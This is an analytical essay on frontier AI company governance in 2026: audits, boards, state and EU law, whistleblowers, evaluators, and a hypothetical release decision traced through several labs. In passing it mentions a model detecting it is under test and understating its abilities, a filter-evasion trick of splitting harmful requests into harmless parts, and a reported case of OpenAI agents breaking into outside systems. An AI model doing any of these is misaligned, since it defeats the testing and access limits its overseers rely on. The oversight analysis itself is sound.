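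The auditor's task is to determine whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the terms quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The published terms do not give the auditor a right to see particular models, test results or internal messages, to interview staff, or to publish anything. Each company will presumably settle these points in a private contract with the auditor it picks.

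The words "as intended" also let the company decide what counts as working. If it intends a filter to stop only the most obvious requests for malicious code, an auditor can truthfully report that the filter works as intended. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises the accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord's best provision is that the auditor reports to directors. Anthropic already has a board committee on safety and risk that could receive the reports. OpenAI might use its Safety and Security Committee, though that belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. The change could be greatest at Google, because Google DeepMind's safety framework doesn't mention Alphabet's board.

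The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company that falsely told customers or investors it was complying might face a deception claim under ordinary law, but one that hired a weak auditor and disclosed that the auditor was weak probably would not. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the commitments as a start.

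### The three lines of defence

The accord resembles the three lines of defence, a system that banks have used for decades. Product teams run the everyday controls and answer for what goes wrong. A separate risk function sets the rules and challenges the product teams' claims. Internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board.

Schuett (2023) describes internal audit as a function that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. It is independent of senior management and usually reports to the board's audit committee. In practice, that independence depends on the board having the final say over the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal.

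Suppose a company wants to release a model that can write working attack code. The product team trains the model to refuse criminals, adds a filter, and reports that the filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests. The risk function suspects the team's test requests were too simple. It brings in its own attackers, who split each request into harmless-looking parts, and finds the filter now blocks only 90 percent. Ten times as many harmful requests get through as the product team claimed, so the risk function advises a delay, but the chief executive makes the decision after hearing both sides.

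Internal audit staff would ask whether the risk function had tested the same version that customers would use, whether anyone had lowered the pass mark after seeing the results, and whether the company had kept the promises it made at its previous release. They would not normally test the filter a third time or vote on the release. If the chief executive had released the model and told the directors only about the 99 percent figure, internal audit could tell them about the 90 percent figure.

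That report might arrive months after the release, because auditors usually work to an annual plan. Internal audit is therefore better at stopping a company from repeating a bad practice than at stopping one dangerous model. It would still have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, two of whom could not find out whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through a safety review.

It is unclear whether the internal team in the accord is a risk function or an internal audit team. Checking that other people's controls work is an auditor's job, and the accord lists internal auditors among those who report to the board committee. But the published terms do not require the team to be independent of management, and in December the White House described the team's job as monitoring model safety, which is what a risk function does. A company might be able to meet the deadline by renaming an existing safety team.

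### The case for internal audit at AI companies

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), an earlier version of Schuett's article, cites a survey in which 86 percent of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build AGI should have an internal audit team. None of these companies seemed to have one at the time.

Schuett argues that AI companies need internal audit because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and because a company may struggle to prevent harm once a model is in use. Auditors can't remove these difficulties, but they can find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and offer worried employees someone to talk to outside their chain of command.

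That contact might have been useful at OpenAI in 2026. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that executives had called for faster testing. An internal auditor could have taken those concerns to the directors without the executives' permission, if staff had trusted the auditor enough to raise them.

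Schuett also concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on its staff's ability to recognise bad practice. The shortage of skill may be the worst of these problems in AI. An auditor with little technical experience can confirm that a team ran its tests on schedule and filed the results, but very few people can tell when a test has understated a model's abilities because the model detected that it was being tested. AI companies want to hire those people to build models.

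### How to design an ethics board

Some companies have set up ethics boards alongside their ordinary risk staff. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett and two colleagues define such a board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization’s ethical behavior". This definition covers bodies with very different powers. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, while Microsoft's Aether committee only advises the company's leaders. An internal review committee at DeepMind played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes, whereas Google's external advisory council lasted just over a week.

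The paper divides the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. A board might review releases, support risk assessments, advise the directors or receive complaints from whistleblowers. A board that does all of these jobs needs far more time and staff than one that only gives an opinion on a few releases a year.

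An oversight body can be an internal committee or a separate organisation under contract. Members of an internal committee hear about problems sooner, but the company can abolish the committee more easily. The company also has to decide who appoints the first members, who can remove them, and how to combine technical knowledge with public trust. Paying members in shares would give them the same interest in a quick release as the staff they review.

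A binding decision is useful only if someone has a duty to obey it, and a contract creates that duty for decisions by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. An advisory board can still have influence if, like DeepMind Health's reviewers, it is allowed to publish its advice.

Meta combines the two approaches. Its Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts and non-binding recommendations on wider policy. An AI company could likewise let a board block individual releases but only advise on general safety policy. The comparison has limits, because Meta's board mostly reviews posts that are already online. Meta can restore or delete a post later, but an AI company can't recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them.

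Access to information affects every other choice about how to design an oversight body. Members who can veto a release but see only management's summary have to guess when to use that power, and their guesses will depend on how cautious or trusting they are. Independent members also need time, staff and the right to question the people who ran the tests.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for companies to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

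| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Internal governance | Companies describe their own practices and must follow them | Much the same as in California | Separate people for running, monitoring and auditing risk |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
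| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework that includes its risk thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow the framework. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally.

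The law requires a company to comply with whatever it has published. If a company writes that its chief executive will not release a model without a safety officer's approval, and the chief executive releases one without it, California's attorney general can sue. The law does not require an internal audit team, an outside audit or an independent board committee.

This gives force to promises that companies could once break freely, such as OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, as Not For Private Gain's criticism of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* suggests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

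New York copied much of California's approach but gave supervision to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The office could develop expertise that an attorney general's staff rarely has.

The EU code comes closest to the three lines of defence. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to have a board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversee severe risks. Executives are responsible for managing these risks. A senior person who does not also run research or product development must support and monitor their work, and someone such as a head of internal audit must check the whole process. Companies must normally bring in independent outside evaluators too, unless, for example, they can't find qualified ones.

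Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

Penalties differ even more than duties. If a company would lose $1 billion by delaying a model for three months, a $1 million fine in California would equal 0.1% of that loss. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $60 billion in annual revenue would be $1.8 billion, more than the delay would cost, but it would come long after the release, if at all. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general goes further than any of these rules on who may halt a release, but it covers only OpenAI.

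### Protection for staff who report dangers

An auditor who visits for a few weeks may miss what employees see every day. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

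Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and must update them every month on the investigation. The developers must tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, which is also how often Anthropic promises to update its board under its release policy.

The protection is narrow because it depends on an employee's job. It covers a safety tester, but a product engineer who finds the same danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly concerns illegal conduct. Many decisions that could worry an engineer, such as releasing a model after weak tests, may be legal.

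New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An ordinary engineer may be better protected in New York than in California. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies that sign the code also agree not to retaliate against staff who report severe risks to the authorities.

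### Evaluators and examiners inside the companies

Some companies now let outside evaluators work almost as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make this credible. Under its conditions, evaluators would have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff, control what they write, and be able to speak directly to the board. Companies would remove only sensitive details from the evaluators' findings, and would do so within a time limit. Evaluators would be protected from lawsuits and from losing their funding if they reach an unwelcome conclusion. Companies would also use several evaluators and let them disclose their disagreements.

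In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture sells services built on Claude under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. This seems to conflict with the open letter, whose signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

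The White House accord has no such conditions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or leave a major risk out of the auditor's instructions. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter accreditation rules.

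Government employees could examine the companies instead. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft had one Republican backer in early December. A separate proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put independent examiners inside companies, modeled on federal supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built.

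An examiner paid by the government does not need the company to renew a contract. But the government would have to compete with AI companies for experts, its priorities can change after an election, and it may be a major customer of the companies it examines.

### Legal backing and the risk of paperwork

Outside rules can strengthen internal safety staff in ways that a company's own policy can't. A risk officer who wants a delay can tell the chief executive that the law requires another test, instead of arguing that the test would be wise. A company that has to maintain a separate risk function can't quietly disband it when money is short. Directors also have a legal reason to discuss a clear written warning before they approve a release, because Delaware's courts protect directors who make informed decisions.

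Many banks had three lines of defence before the financial crisis of 2008, but *Changing Banking for Good*, the 2013 report of Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue. An AI company could make the same mistake if it appointed a head of internal audit but its leading researchers ignored that person.

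Auditors who depend on their clients are another old problem. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress made the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for hiring and paying the company's financial auditor. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect auditors. The AI accord includes none of these protections, although a company could adopt the first by letting its board committee choose the auditor.

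A field experiment suggests that such details can change what auditors report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally picked and paid the auditor that measured its pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

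AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. This would probably work less well than in Gujarat, where auditors measured known pollutants against fixed limits and a second team could repeat the measurement. AI evaluators have few agreed limits, and METR's close reading of Anthropic's research figures drew on several earlier reviews of the same company. Random assignment would make evaluators less dependent on their clients, but each new evaluator would need months to learn how the company works.

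## One release decision traced through the companies

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in two weeks and expects it to earn $1 billion a quarter. A late test shows that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. Its safeguards stop 90 percent of harmful requests, but the company's minimum is 99 percent. Engineers need three months to close the gap. A competitor already sells a comparable model, and the chief executive wants to launch on time.

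The closest real case is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) covered. The main difference is the chief executive's wish, as there is no public sign that anyone had to overrule OpenAI's chief executive.

Some of the steps below are better established than others. "Documented" means a company or public authority has published the rule or fact. "Reported" means it comes from journalists, critics or witnesses, and "unknown" means no public source appears to settle it.

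### Who hears about the failed test

OpenAI has published the most detailed release process of the three companies. Testers describe the model's abilities in a Capabilities Report, and staff describe the planned protections, with evidence of how well they work, in a Safeguards Report. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which management appoints (documented). The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release, but it does not automatically receive either report under this policy. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had asked for data before final reviews, so it probably hears of some problems in time (reported). It is unknown whether managers would have to tell the committee about this problem before the launch.

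At Anthropic, the result would reach Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must both approve the risk assessment (documented). The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive reports on a model's safeguards before its release (reported). The full board is entitled to a Risk Report only after Amodei and the officer have approved it (documented).

Google DeepMind's safety policy has an unnamed "governance function" approve risky models. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before the current version of that policy, identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that "approves model releases" (documented). The two are probably the same body, in which case the forum would see the failed test.

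Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members, which advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. The council gives some Alphabet directors a regular place to discuss safety, but no published rule requires anyone to show them the results for a particular model, so it is unknown whether they would hear about this one.

### The decision and the competitor's model

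Sam Altman or his delegate would make the release decision at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make it at Anthropic. Both arrangements are documented. At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum would decide, but it is not known who sits on the forum or whether a more senior executive can overrule it, because Google's report covers neither.

OpenAI's advisory group can propose alternatives to launching or waiting, such as selling the model only to customers the company has vetted. A chief executive two weeks from a launch would probably find that attractive, because it preserves the launch date and some of the revenue. It would also keep the model away from most criminals if the vetting worked.

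The competitor's product makes a launch easier to defend, though the companies weigh it differently. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

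OpenAI could use this exception to launch with a filter that stopped 90 percent of harmful requests if the competitor's filter stopped only 80 percent, but not if the competitor's stopped 95 percent. The advisory group also considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the exception's conditions do not apply to that judgment. A group that wanted to approve the launch might therefore not need the exception.

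Google DeepMind can likewise treat a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk, and its policy does not require it to announce this. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the same argument (documented), so people outside management can become involved. That approval might not fall within these two weeks, since Risk Reports follow their own timetable.

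A company's earlier promise to pause might once have settled whether to launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do, which in this case would favour the launch.

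### Who outside management can stop the launch

OpenAI's SSC can halt the release (documented). If the committee has five members and decides by majority, Kolter and Paul Christiano would need one more vote to halt it. The other three members are also directors of the company that stands to lose the $1 billion. OpenAI's charter forbids them to consider that loss, but Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

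How quickly the committee can act is unknown. Five people can hold a call within a day, so two weeks should be enough if they hear about the test early. If they hear about it the night before the launch, they could still order a short delay to read the evidence, since a short delay is easier to agree on than a three-month one.

Anthropic's board can order a delay, but nobody has to consult it, so a director would first have to learn of the problem and get the others to meet. If the directors elected by the Trust refused to act, the trustees would probably need more than two weeks to find and elect replacements. Outside reviewers would take even longer, and their findings are not binding.

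No one outside Google has a published right to stop the launch at Google DeepMind. Alphabet's board could order a delay, but it would depend on managers to tell it about the launch.

Governments could also act against any of these companies. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and California could sue if OpenAI broke that commitment. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, which this model would bring in in a little over two hours, and the state would probably learn of the breach only after the launch.

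The federal government has moved much faster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. It used an export-control directive, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. This is the only case here in which someone outside a company is known to have stopped a model that management had decided to release. But the government acted for its own reasons, and only after the model was on sale.

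### Who can remove the people who say no

At OpenAI, the Foundation's board can probably remove members of the committee, although the rules for doing so are unknown. To save the launch, Altman would have to persuade enough of the board's directors to replace a majority of the committee, and the new members would then have to reverse the decision.

At Anthropic, the answer depends on who objects. If the Responsible Scaling Officer refuses to approve the launch, Amodei may be able to appoint someone else (unknown). If the Trust's directors order the delay, only the Trust can remove them without cause (documented). The founders and employees can together overrule the Trust (reported), but they are unlikely to organise that for a launch planned for the same month.

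The members of Google DeepMind's forum presumably work for Google, which could replace them without a stockholder vote or public notice. The rules for replacing them are unknown.

The overseers' own money matters too, but they have more at stake in the share price than in lost sales. Amodei owns about 1.4 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Even if the entire $1 billion in lost sales were profit, his share would be only about $14 million. But if the delay caused the share price to fall by 5 percent, his stake would lose about $1 billion on paper. An overseer with a lot of stock therefore has more reason to worry about how investors will react to the news. They might react well, as Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause in November. The trustees own no Anthropic stock, so they don't have this worry.

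### Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg would make the final decision. He is chief executive and chairs the board, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes (documented). If the other directors voted to delay the model, he could replace them with people who would release it. He could also delay it himself, even if every other stockholder wanted the revenue.

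Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through similar shares, but neither runs the company day to day.

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta's safety framework with adding detail on how the company identifies risks, but advises Meta to set up a way of auditing whether staff follow it. The institute also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage an employee who knew about the failed test from speaking publicly. Meta's Oversight Board has no power over the release of models.

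Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess every year whether it was keeping its commitment to society and the environment, and to publish a report.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over its mission. It made no announcement, and the change came to light the following year through state records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes. The old status would not have given anyone a veto over the launch. It would have made it easier for directors to justify a delay, and a later assessment might have told the public how they had weighed the risk.

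SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI. Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported the deal on 2 February. In May Musk confirmed that xAI would no longer be a separate company and that its products would carry the SpaceXAI name. SpaceX listed its shares in June, raising $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to *Following the merger* on the technology site it-daily.

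A corporate group that also runs rockets, satellites and a social network now makes the release decision that used to belong to a small AI company's board. Musk leads the group and is its largest stockholder. Its directors could stop a model release under ordinary company law, but it is unknown whether anyone would tell them if the model failed a test.

It is also unclear whether the test would lead to any decision. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a model's crossing of a threshold to the decision to release it. Its evidence ended on 3 June, before SpaceX promised the White House in September that it would form an internal safety team and hire an auditor.

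Safe Superintelligence has tried to avoid the problem by having no product to launch. Ilya Sutskever founded it with two colleagues in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. While it keeps to this plan, the company has no launch date or quarterly sales to protect and no customers to lose to a competitor.

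The plan mostly postpones commercial pressure rather than removing it. Investors have put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence and presumably expect a return. If the company ever has a product, all of that return will depend on one release, of a model far more powerful than the one in this example. A dangerous model could also do harm inside the laboratory, where a veto over releases would not help. It is unknown who could overrule Sutskever.

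### The answers side by side

The table leaves out Safe Superintelligence because it has no release to oversee. Anthropic has two rows because its board and its Trust have different powers.

| Overseer | Who appoints the overseers | What they are told | What they can stop | Who can remove them | What they own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Presumably Google's managers (unknown) | What launch reviews find (documented) | Model releases (documented) | Presumably Google's managers (unknown) | Unknown |
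| OpenAI's SSC | The Foundation's board (documented) | The chair gets what company directors get (documented); data before some releases (reported) | OpenAI's releases (documented), but apparently not Microsoft's | Probably the Foundation's board (unknown) | The Foundation received 26% of the company (documented); one member owns shares in a supplier (reported) |
| Anthropic's board | The Trust elects four directors and the founders three (documented) | Risk Reports, after managers approve them (documented) | Any release, by overruling the chief executive (documented) | Whoever elected them (documented) | Founders on the board own large stakes (documented); others unknown |
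| Anthropic's Trust | The existing trustees (documented) | Regular briefings (documented); reports before releases (reported) | Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with competitors (documented) | Fellow trustees, who can decline to renew a term (documented) | No Anthropic stock (documented) |
| Meta's board | Zuckerberg, through his votes (documented) | Unknown | Any release, until Zuckerberg replaces them (documented) | Zuckerberg (documented) | Zuckerberg held 13.6% of the equity (documented); others unknown |
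| SpaceX's board, for xAI | SpaceX's stockholders (documented) | Unknown | Any release (documented) | SpaceX's stockholders (documented) | Musk is the largest stockholder (documented); others unknown |

Every one of these companies has someone who could legally stop the launch. The companies differ more in whether that person would hear about the failed test, and some of the table's least certain entries are in the column on information. OpenAI's committee is the only body in the table that sits outside the company's management and has an explicit veto over releases. Anthropic's trustees are the only overseers known to have no financial stake, but they can directly block a release in only one unusual case.

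### How the AI Safety Index grades governance

The Future of Life Institute published its latest grades in July 2026. It gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

The Institute's staff collect evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six categories. They use published policies, research and news reports, and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then grade the companies in the categories closest to their expertise. They judge each company against a fixed standard rather than against the other companies. The Institute converts the letter grades into numbers, averages the experts' grades in each category, and then averages the six category scores to get an overall grade.

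Companies with more outside oversight generally have higher governance grades. The exception is Anthropic, whose grade is a full letter above OpenAI's even though OpenAI has a committee with an explicit veto over releases and Anthropic does not.

One explanation is that only one of the category's four indicators concerns the company's structure and whether it has enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. The other three concern how much of the whistleblowing policy is public, how good it is, and whether staff can safely use it. The experts decide how to weight the indicators, so a company could earn a good grade largely because employees can report a dangerous launch, even if nobody outside management has to approve the launch.

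The Index covers independent oversight of risk in a separate category, safety frameworks, where Anthropic received a B− and OpenAI a C+. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed or which indicators mattered most to them.

The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems and before Christiano joined its committee. Anthropic's B is also based on evidence from before its founders had 50.1 percent of the general vote.

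The Institute acknowledges that it cannot check most of what companies tell it, and that secrecy is hard to tell apart from bad practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, though it counts towards information sharing, not governance. Some of xAI's low marks may therefore reflect its silence rather than bad practice, but an outsider trying to predict what xAI would do with the failed test would also struggle to tell the two apart.

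In its written advice, the Institute finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives, and the Launch Review forum's name doesn't show whether it has that power. The Institute also recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the Safety Advisory Group. In the invented launch, that would stop Altman from releasing the model against the group's advice, but he and his colleagues would still choose the group's members every year unless OpenAI changed that rule too.
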